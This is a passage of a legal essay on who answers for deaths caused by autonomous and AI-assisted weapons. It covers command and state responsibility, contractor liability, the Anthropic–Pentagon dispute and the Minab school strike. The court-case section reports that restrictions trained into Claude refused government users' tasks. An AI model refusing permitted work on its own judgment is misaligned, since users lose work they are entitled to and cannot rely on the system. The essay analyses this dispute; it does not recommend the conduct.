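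Information can also come from outside the weapon, such as mistakes in training exercises, technical reports of a defect, and press accounts. The repeated American warnings to Israeli officers about the model that estimated how many civilians remained in Gaza are one example. A commander cannot plead ignorance of the technology. Spadaro, drawing partly on Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021), argues that a commander must understand the weapon well enough to tell whether his forces can use it lawfully, and must make sure that operators know how it fails and how to deactivate it.

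How many errors amount to notice depends on what testers told him to expect. Suppose they said that the munition misidentifies 1 percent of its targets, and four of its first 50 strikes hit the wrong object. If the testers were right and the errors were independent, the chance of four or more would be

$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{50}{i}(0.01)^i(0.99)^{50-i}\approx 0.0016$$

That probability is about one in 600, so the commander has good reason to think the figure is wrong. A single error would be much weaker evidence, because at least one would occur in about 39 percent of such runs even if the figure were right. But the cause of an error can matter more than the number of errors. If the first incident report shows that the software mistakes a common type of water tank for a radar, he should expect the error to recur wherever there are such tanks.

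A problem can also go unnoticed in a log. In the hypothetical radar strike, the munition would have recorded a correct identification, a forecast of four deaths and a ceiling of five, so anyone reading the entry would think the strike had succeeded. A staff officer would have to compare the entry with another unit's report that the missile launcher was already gone to notice the fault. An army that wants its commanders to have notice of such faults would need to link strike logs to a count of the dead and to later intelligence about what each target was worth. It should also send the resulting reports to the officers who launch the weapon, who could then stop using it. If they did not, they could no longer say they were unaware of the danger.

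### The officer who set the ceiling

Command responsibility fits the headquarters officer in that strike badly. If he was a staff officer who drafted the ceiling for a general to sign, he had influence over the battalion commander but no power to discipline him or withdraw his munitions, much like Delalić. If he was the theatre commander, he did have effective control, but command responsibility also requires a crime by a subordinate, and the battalion commander committed none because he reasonably believed that the launcher still worked.

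Suppose instead that the battalion commander had read that the launcher was gone and launched anyway, virtually certain that civilians would die for almost no military gain. That would be a crime, but one such launch would not make the theatre commander liable for failing to prevent it unless he had some warning. Reports on his desk of twenty strikes on useless radars might be enough. He would then have had to take a specific step, such as requiring proof of each radar's value or lowering the ceiling to zero. He would also be liable if he learned of the crime later and did not investigate it or refer it to prosecutors.

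Even then, the charge would fit his conduct poorly. Command responsibility applies to a superior who should have forbidden what his subordinates did. Here the subordinates stayed within a limit he set. His fault was deciding to permit five deaths regardless of the target's value, and a charge of failing to supervise his officers would not cover that decision.

A direct liability case would examine the decision itself, including what he knew when he set the number, why he left out military value, and whether he meant commanders to leave it out too. International courts give direct liability priority when the same conduct supports both charges, and treat the accused's command position as a reason for a heavier sentence. On the original facts, however, a direct charge also fails, because he knew nothing about this radar.

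The superior could still face discipline. Article 86 of the Protocol refers to "penal or disciplinary responsibility" and applies when a subordinate breaches the rules, even if the breach is not a crime. If the battalion commander carelessly left the report about the launcher unread, he may have breached his duty to take precautions. A superior who had information that his units were launching munitions without checking recent intelligence, and did nothing about it, could lose his command even if no court could convict either of them.

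## Liability of the state and of the contractor

Even if no court can convict anyone for the radar strike, the state that launched the munition may be responsible for it. A claimant has to show that the conduct was attributable to the state and breached an international obligation. The state then has to repair the harm, usually by paying money.

### Attribution

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts accept most of them as customary law. Under Article 4, anything a state organ, such as an army or a defence ministry, does in that capacity is an act of the state. Under Article 7, this remains true when officials or soldiers exceed their authority or disobey orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for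 "all acts" of the members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". A 1907 Hague convention has very similar wording, so a state that has not joined the Protocol cannot easily avoid the rule.

A claimant therefore doesn't have to find out who set which limit. If an operator had secretly raised the casualty ceiling from five to fifty, he would have disobeyed orders, but the state would still be responsible for the attacks that followed. The engineer's conduct is not normally attributable to the state, because he works for a private company and the state did not direct his work. This makes little difference to the claim, because the army itself launches the munitions that use his threshold.

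Attribution works the same way for an autonomous weapon. State responsibility does not depend on any individual's guilt, so judges would not have to decide whether the commander or the software chose the radar.

### Whose expectation counts

The breach is harder to prove, because the proportionality rule refers to what the attacker expected. In the radar strike, the munition's software had calculated the expected harm $H$, another unit knew that the military advantage $A$ was close to zero, and the commander knew neither. If a state breaches the rule only when one person knew both, it could avoid responsibility by keeping the two kinds of information apart.

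A court could instead combine what different units of the armed forces knew. The *Galić* judges put a reasonable person in the attacker's position, and in a claim against a state the attacker is arguably the whole army, including the unit that destroyed the launcher. The court would then have to decide whether a competent army would have passed on the news of the launcher's destruction within an hour. No international court appears to have settled how to combine knowledge in this way.

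The duty to take feasible precautions gives claimants an easier argument. On 5 June 1998, Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in Mekele, Ethiopia, killing more than fifty civilians. A claims commission set up by the two states was not persuaded that Eritrea had aimed at civilians. It thought inexperienced crews might have loaded the same inaccurate target data into two aircraft's computers. In 2004 it still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, without establishing who had made the mistake.

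The families in the radar strike could likewise argue that the army should have linked its strike reports to its munitions, or set a time limit on the search. The army would probably reply that enemy jamming made this impossible. Judges can resolve that dispute about equipment and procedures without deciding what anyone was thinking.

### Why victims seldom receive compensation

A state can owe compensation that no court has the power to order. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both consent. Both had consented when the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda over the conduct of Ugandan troops in Congo. In 2005 the court held Uganda responsible whether or not the troops had disobeyed instructions, and in 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million of the more than $11 billion Congo had asked for. The United States and Israel withdrew their general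 acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so another state can now sue them there only under a particular treaty or with their agreement.

Victims cannot bring a case at the ICJ themselves. If they sue in their own country, the foreign state can usually claim immunity. The ICJ confirmed in 2012 that this immunity covers what armed forces do during a war, even when the claims concern Nazi war crimes.

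National law is usually the obstacle to claims in the attacking state's own courts. American law keeps the government immune from claims over "the combatant activities of the military" in wartime and, under a separate exception, from claims that arise abroad. Israeli legislation also exempts the state from claims over acts of war. Relatives of those killed in Colonel Klein's 2009 air strike at Kunduz sued Germany, but its highest civil court rejected the claims in 2016, partly because it held that the law on official liability did not cover military operations abroad. The government had already paid $5,000 for each of about a hundred victims, as humanitarian help and without accepting liability.

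Such payments depend heavily on how much pressure the victims' government can apply. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the computerised Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the US government and companies that had built Aegis, but a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992. Iran had also brought a case at the ICJ under a treaty, and the United States settled that case in 1996, agreeing to pay up to $300,000 for each victim without admitting liability. That maximum was sixty times the Kunduz payment, and Afghan families had no comparable case that Germany needed to settle.

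### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who opposes convicting commanders for what unpredictable weapons do, proposed another way to compensate victims in *War Torts* (2016). States would be responsible for serious violations of IHL, which she called "war torts", even if nobody had committed a crime. She warned that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, developed to deal with similar harm from the machines of the Industrial Revolution.

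In a later article with the same main title, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) extended the idea to lawful attacks, because nobody is currently liable for lawful but unintended harm. Under the first version, the four families bereaved by the radar strike would have to prove a serious violation, but the strike may have been lawful. Under the second, they would mainly have to prove that the munition killed their relatives.

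Liability without fault could also supply part of the comparison missing from the munition's software. If the army had to pay for each death, the headquarters would have a reason to ask whether attacking a radar was worth the likely compensation. The payments would have to be large enough to affect that decision, however. Five deaths would cost $25,000 at the Kunduz rate, which may be less than the price of the munition, and $1.5 million at the highest rate in the airliner settlement.

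A common objection is that a rich state could treat compensation as the price of killing civilians. Compensation also does not condemn anyone. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued for personal accountability because punishment deters future crimes and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned. Crootof answers that war torts would complement criminal law. That is reasonable in theory, but a government that has paid the families may find it easier to close the criminal investigation.

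The practical objections are probably more serious. The states that carry out the most air strikes would pay the most, so they have little reason to agree. Claimants would need evidence from a battlefield that the attacker or an armed group may control. A scheme that covered only autonomous weapons could also encourage armies to use piloted aircraft even where those kill more civilians. Crootof's later version avoids this last problem by covering other weapons too.

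### The manufacturer's liability

State immunity does not automatically protect the company that made the munition. Product liability law may require a manufacturer to compensate people injured by its defective product, in many countries even if the manufacturer was not negligent. The families could argue that a weapon has a defective design if its targeting calculation includes civilian deaths but not the target's value.

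American manufacturers have a special defence to such claims. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash during a training exercise. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military's contract required one that opened outward. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is protected from a claim over the design of military equipment if

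1. the government signed off on detailed specifications for the equipment,
2. the manufacturer followed those specifications, and
3. it told the government about any dangers the design would create.

The defence generally does not cover stock products or features that the specifications did not address. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, for example, the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature.

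The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) limits contractors' protection further. A Taliban operative who worked for a contractor at an American base in Afghanistan built a bomb there that killed five people and wounded seventeen. The Army blamed the contractor's poor supervision. By six votes to three, the justices let a wounded soldier's lawsuit proceed. They held that the combat exception protects the government's own decisions, and that a contractor can share that protection only where its conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own". On this reasoning, the companies that built Aegis would probably have to show that the Navy had chosen the features the families complained about.

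If the radar munition were American, the families could not sue the manufacturer over the ceiling of five, because a headquarters chose it. The 0.9 threshold would not help them either, since the munition identified the radar correctly. Their best claim would be that the software ignored military value. That claim might survive if the contract required only that the munition find radars and respect a ceiling, because the specifications, as with the air conditioner, would not have addressed the disputed feature. If the military had specifically rejected a check on military value after the manufacturer warned it of the danger, the manufacturer would very likely win.

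This gives companies a good reason to warn the military in writing, but suing them would still be hard. Foreign families would also have to persuade an American court to hear the case and argue over which country's law applies. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the dissenting justices in *Hencely* feared that such trials would require classified documents and the cross-examination of commanders. Their concern applies strongly to targeting software because its test results and settings are usually secret.

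### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that might be liable for what its product does has an interest in limiting how customers use it. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, has been fighting the Pentagon in court over whether it may set such limits.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the military used a government version of Claude from March 2025 under a policy that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, partly because it did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

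The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who could rule out a use. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers and that they would never hold a veto over it. When the company still refused, he designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which led to two court cases.

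Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier but found that it had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also found that the usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority upheld the designation under the second statute, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. It relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude itself. These restrictions had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users, and a recent dispute over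 an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not on the company's opinions.

The tech industry association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in the case, describes the dissent in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress wrote the statute to deal with deliberate subversion by "nefarious actors". She objected that the majority's reading would make any contractor a security risk if it was willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considered unreasonable.

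The two courts emphasised different kinds of limit. One is a contract term, which the military can see and reject before buying. The other is a restriction that a company trains into a model. This is an embedded tradeoff, and the user may discover it only when the model refuses a task during an operation. The Pentagon's argument is much stronger for the second kind. Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The state is also internationally responsible for its attacks, which is a good reason to give it the final say over them, but that does not require a company to sell its product for a purpose it considers unsafe.

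On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

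Anthropic's warnings could matter in a later claim for damages. If the military obtained the right to all lawful uses, put Claude in an autonomous weapon, and killed civilians by mistake, the government could hardly say that nobody had warned it the model was unreliable. Anthropic could cite the same warnings to meet the third condition in *Boyle*, but it might fail the first, because a company that designs a general-purpose model is not following the military's precise specifications. Anthropic could then be liable for a use it had advised against.

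The radar munition's manufacturer would face a similar choice if it discovered that the munition's software ignored military value. It could refuse to supply the munition unless the army confirmed each radar's value before launch. Under the September ruling, an American defence secretary who considered that condition unreasonable might be able to exclude the company from military contracts. Selling the munition with a written warning would carry less commercial risk, but civilians' safety would then depend on the army acting on the warning.

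## The strike on the Minab school

Fault is harder to find in real cases than in the invented radar strike, where the facts are complete. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 120 children. Much of the public account comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters, because the Pentagon has not released its findings.

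American officers apparently mistook the school for part of a naval base. As far as anyone has shown, a person approved the strike. The case therefore raises the question of who is accountable when each office relies on a wrong classification passed on by the one before, and is not an example of software making a proportionality judgment.

### The attack and the death toll

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) cites satellite images that show a wall being built between the school and the base in 2016. The school also had a website with photographs of girls in uniform. Some pupils were the children of IRGC officers and others came from the town, but a parent's occupation does not change a child's civilian status.

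The Associated Press (AP) reconstructed the morning of the strike in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, and teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. One father heard the explosions ten minutes after picking up his ten-year-old son. He had also offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. The provincial governor put the strike at 10:45, according to Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school*.

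The London monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded in the attack. AP reports that the group identified 157 victims by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under and 26 school staff. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also gives 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and some early legal analyses cited at least 175. The count of 157 has the best support because researchers matched it to names, but it could be too low, since rescuers could not recognise many of the remains.

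The missiles were almost certainly American. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next to the school that day, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that no other country in the war is known to operate Tomahawks. By 11 March, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. President Trump first blamed Iran, and four months after the strike he still said, "I don't think it was us."

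The military itself has come closer to an admission, saying that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base, according to Airwars. A separate Airwars case file records that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads U.S. Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, later denied any link between American munitions and 38 other damaged schools and health facilities in Iran. His denial did not cover the Minab school.

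### How the building stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the armed forces with information about foreign militaries, still listed the school as part of the base. Officers at Central Command used that listing to create the coordinates for the strike, according to preliminary findings that officials described to The New York Times.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst flagged the change in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The note never reached the commanders. An anonymous American official similarly told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years before the strike, but that the information did not spread between agencies. Staff reviewed the building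 several times, but nobody corrected the database.

That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office criticised the system's long-standing deficiencies in 2020, so officials had known for years that its entries might be unreliable, even if they did not know about this one.

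Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind each target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for intelligence, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

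A no-strike list, the Pentagon's register of protected places such as schools and hospitals, could have caught the error independently. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told AP that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the centre stopped its work on updating these lists. Kumar cites a ProPublica finding that Hegseth's Pentagon had dismantled 90 percent of its teams for reducing civilian harm.

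The cuts probably removed a chance to find the error, but they did not create it. Bryant also said that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he worked there. The analyst's note had been in the wrong tool since 2019, and the two systems stayed unconnected under three successive administrations. Nobody can tell whether Bryant's colleagues would have reached Minab in time if they had kept their jobs.

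### Maven's part

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program for planning strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that American forces used it to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

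In March, people familiar with the campaign and former military officials told the news site Semafor that human analysts were to blame for the school strike (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They said the compound was probably on a target list that Central Command had built over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it already had on file.

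Bloomberg published a different account in September, based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. Military records still labelled the school an IRGC facility, and it was among the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day. The sources said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and the program had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. They also said civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. Erfan's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), overstates the blame placed on AI, because the officials also cited flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

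Both accounts could be largely right. If an old entry on the list became one of Maven's recommendations, people made the original mistake and the software passed it on. Just Security raised this possibility in March, warning that Maven may have given the DIA's old label "a false aura of analytical confidence". Bloomberg's account of what Maven did deserves more weight because its sources had worked on the review, while Semafor published less than three weeks after the strike. But outsiders cannot check either account until the Pentagon publishes the evidence.

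Albergotti also argued that AI would be unlikely to make such an error, because a simple internet search could have found the school. A later simulation by the testing company Vals casts doubt on this. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian school as a target in 69 to 72 percent of trials. The result shows that a capable model can make this kind of mistake, though a simulation with a newer model is not evidence of what Maven did in February.

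A program can find a school's website only if people have connected it to the internet and told it what to do when sources disagree. In *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo, a specialist in criminal responsibility for autonomous weapons, notes that planners can choose which datasets a system like Maven draws on, and that it has functions that flag old data and call for further checks. If the military used AI for this strike and fed it outdated data, she argues, failing to configure it properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions.

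Somebody has to decide how old a record can be before an analyst must look at the place again, and that decision is the closest this case comes to an embedded tradeoff. A short limit protects civilians but removes targets from the list until staff recheck them, while a long limit, or none, keeps the list full. At Central Command's pace, even small error rates matter. If 1 percent of entries were out of date, about ten of the first 1,000 targets would be the wrong places.

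A casualty ceiling would not have helped. An officer who believes a building is a naval office with no civilians inside will forecast zero civilian deaths, which is within even the strictest limit.

### Whether the strike broke the law of war

Lawyers broadly agree that the strike probably violated international humanitarian law. More than 100 international law experts based in the United States, including Michael Schmitt, said so in a joint statement on 2 April. The main reason is the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The school was a fixed building on a list that planners had years to prepare, whereas officers chasing a moving launcher may have only minutes to check it. Ordinary satellite images showed that the school was no longer part of the base. Just Security finds the reliance on old data hard to reconcile with the duty to verify.

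The best argument for the officers rests on the standard in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which is whether they acted in good faith on the information available at the time. Kumar notes that, under the manual, mistakes and poor military judgment do not by themselves violate the duty to take precautions. The argument therefore depends largely on what counts as available. The officers at Central Command may never have seen the analyst's note, but their government had held it since 2019. In a claim for state responsibility, the note would count against the United States if the court combined what different agencies knew.

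Whether officers could have stopped the attack after the first missile depends partly on timing. Just Security describes three strikes on the compound and reports that after the first, the principal moved the children to a prayer room, where the second hit them. The UN mission found that two cruise missiles hit the school, and AP could not establish the number. Officers had another chance to stop if they had time to see the result of one missile before they launched or redirected the next, but they may not have had that chance if the missiles were already on their way with fixed coordinates. The Pentagon has the launch times, which would help to settle this.

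### Whether anyone committed a crime

*The Iranian School Strike* (Rona 2026) points out that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. The likely charge is an attack on civilians or a civilian object, and the legal analyses disagree on whether anyone had the required mental element.

According to Just Security, a conviction under the Rome Statute is unlikely because the statute requires intent and knowledge, and nobody who planned the strike seems to have known that the building was a school. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, relies on the ICTY's broader standard, under which recklessness is enough. She would want investigators to find out whether the school was on a no-strike list and, if so, why nobody consulted the list. If planners had no such list for Minab, she thinks striking there at all on a school day may have been reckless.

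Bo goes further than either. She accepts that a failure to verify is not itself a war crime, but treats a gross failure as evidence of the attackers' state of mind. She argues that the violation was so apparent and its result so foreseeable that it would be hard to deny that those who chose the target intended an unlawful attack or knowingly accepted the risk of one.

That inference seems too strong on the present evidence. An officer who approved the target after seeing that the latest image was seven years old may well have been reckless, but one who saw only a current-looking label from the DIA may not have thought about the risk. Bo recognised in earlier work that software can stop users from noticing a risk. Evidence that people at the Pentagon knew their lists were generally old would help a prosecutor, but she would still have to connect that knowledge to someone who worked on this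 target.

The UN mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). For the school, it named the crime of directing an attack against a civilian object. This is the most authoritative outside finding so far, but reasonable grounds are a much lower standard than a criminal court needs, and the finding does not convict any individual. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) returned in November to the evidence of a violation. They took up American accountability in *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

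The choice of standard may matter little in practice, because no available court seems likely to apply the broader one. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the ICC, so the ICC has no jurisdiction unless Iran accepts it or the UN Security Council refers the case. The American military generally reads "willfully" as "deliberately", which excludes recklessness.

### Who could face a military charge

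According to Just Security, dereliction of duty is the most realistic charge. American targeting doctrine would help a prosecutor identify the duty, because it requires current target data and instructs officers not to simply accept inherited labels.

Applying this to the people involved is harder. The analyst who noticed the school did the job as far as the available tool allowed. Whoever maintained the DIA entry may be a civilian outside military law. A military lawyer who reviewed the target would have seen the same wrong label as everyone else. That leaves the Central Command officers who turned the entry into a target and the commander who approved it. If Central Command skipped target vetting, lawyers for these officers would point out that the step was optional.

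Murder and manslaughter charges look even less promising. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer who generally doubts that mistaken strikes are unlawful, has compared using them for targeting decisions to "forcing a square peg through a round hole".

Just Security also doubts that command responsibility applies, because there is no evidence that anyone warned senior commanders about the building. Just Security uses the Rome Statute's knowledge test for civilian superiors, which is harder to meet than the "should have known" test for military commanders. The larger obstacle is that command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and each subordinate here may have honestly believed the label.

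Kumar argues that Hegseth's cuts, his removal of senior military lawyers and his attacks on "stupid" rules of engagement may form a pattern of recklessness that made the strike possible. Her argument supports a congressional investigation better than a prosecution. A minister who shrinks an office isn't making a decision about any particular building, and a court would struggle to show that the office would have saved the school. Congress can ask why he cut the office, or restore its funding, without that proof.

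### What accountability has followed

In March the military opened a formal inquiry led by a general from outside the chain of command. By July, much of the work was complete and Central Command was reviewing the findings. Hegseth said he would release the report "when the appropriate time is right". Lawmakers demanded its release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Armed Services Committee, told AP that Congress had not received enough information.

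On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date for the report. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that the report had been nearly finished for months. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

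No disciplinary action, prosecution or payment to the families has become public either. The military acted much faster after it killed ten civilians with a missile in Kabul in August 2021, accepting responsibility and describing the operation in less than a month. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 is closer to Minab, because intelligence officers had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav military agency. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others the following year, and the United States paid China and the victims' families. But China, unlike Iran, was a major power with which Washington wanted to repair relations.

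Such an inquiry can recommend discipline, but Kumar argues that it does not meet the state's duties to prosecute war crimes and make full reparation. She notes that earlier American inquiries into mistaken strikes mostly examined whether troops had followed the rules of engagement, without investigating possible war crimes.

The Pentagon has meanwhile expanded its use of Maven. In March, three weeks after the strike, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported on a memo that gives the software stable, long-term funding. By September, Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

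More automatic checking could well prevent another strike like the one on the Minab school if the software compares each target with recent images, public maps and analysts' notes in other tools, but it will achieve little if it checks the target database against itself. Central Command would also have to name an officer who must resolve any discrepancy before the target goes forward. If that officer ignored a warning that a building listed as naval had a school's website, it would be much harder for him to claim that he hadn't been told.

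## The argument that there is an accountability gap

Neither the invented radar strike nor the real one on Minab offers a person whom a court could clearly convict. Some philosophers and campaigners see this as a general problem with handing parts of a targeting decision to machines. They call it an accountability gap, in which a wrongful harm occurs and nobody can properly answer for it. Applied to embedded tradeoffs, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

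1. Someone must answer for a wrongful killing in war.
2. A person answers only for what they controlled and could foresee.
3. When people fix the tradeoff in software beforehand, nobody both makes the judgment and knows the circumstances of the strike.
4. A machine cannot answer for anything.
5. So nobody answers for the killing.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the argument its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007), which concluded that it would be unethical to send weapons with sophisticated artificial intelligence to war unless someone could be responsible for their decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, turned the argument into a legal case for a ban.

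Both works deal with machines that choose targets in ways their users cannot predict. The third premise above adapts their argument to a different problem. The radar munition operated as configured, but the people who chose the settings and the commander who launched it each had only part of the information they needed.

### Whether someone must answer for every death

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the people killed. He argues that if nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, they die "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who decided or why.

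Accidents complicate this argument, because a shell with a faulty fuze can kill a family even though everyone who made and fired it was careful. Sparrow accepts this. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he thinks anti-personnel mines are already such weapons. One radar strike without a guilty party therefore proves little, but he would have a serious objection to a munition that regularly caused such strikes.

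The objection that autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians is harder to answer. An autonomous munition might kill half as many civilians as pilots do but leave nobody to blame for those deaths. An army that rejected it because nobody could be blamed would let more people die so that it could prosecute someone afterwards. Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, expects autonomous weapons to misidentify targets less often than soldiers, who are prone to fear, anger and cognitive biases.

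Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody can make this comparison properly. States have not agreed on how many errors are tolerable, and there are no good statistics on how often people choose the wrong target. This is a good reason to distrust promises of fewer deaths. But if an army did have solid evidence that a weapon killed far fewer civilians, the harm of having nobody to prosecute would have to be weighed against the lives saved, and it would probably not be enough reason to forbid the weapon.

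The first premise also does not specify who "someone" is. Human Rights Watch concedes that it would be relatively easy to assign responsibility to the state that used the weapon, and limits its claim to personal accountability. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) treats state responsibility as less certain, because a system may act without specific human direction. But a state is responsible for what its army does, and the army launched the weapon, regardless of who or what picked the target. The conclusion is therefore plausible only if it means that no individual is accountable.

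### Control and foresight

A driver who falls asleep and hits someone has no control over the car at that moment, but he is still to blame because he chose to drive while exhausted. Someone who launches a weapon they do not understand may likewise be at fault for launching it, even before it attacks anything.

Michael Schmitt has similarly argued that people decide how to program an autonomous weapon and when to launch it, and remain accountable for those decisions. Charles Dunlap, a retired American general and military lawyer, subtitled his 2016 article on the supposed gap *Much Ado About Nothing?*. The Lieber Institute article accepts that there is a gap, but adds that a commander who deploys a weapon with foreseeable and serious targeting defects can be liable for war crimes.

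Sparrow anticipated the reply that the user of a robot is responsible for what it does, just as an artillery officer accepts the risk that shells will land off target and is responsible if they do. He answers that a truly autonomous weapon is different because its orders influence what it does but do not determine it. In his example, an aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

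This answer does not help much with embedded tradeoffs. Sparrow himself says that existing autonomous weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The radar munition compared a forecast of four deaths with a limit of five and had no reasons of its own, so on his account its commander would be in much the same position as the artillery officer. A neural network is less predictable than that comparison, but the artillery officer doesn't know where each shell will land either, and testers can measure how often the network fails.

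Earlier fault is a good reason to blame a commander who launches an untested weapon, but a weaker reason to blame the commander who used the radar munition. Officials had reviewed and approved that munition, so he had good reason to believe it was fit to use. If he was wrong, the earlier fault belongs mainly to the people who designed and approved it, and they knew nothing about this radar.

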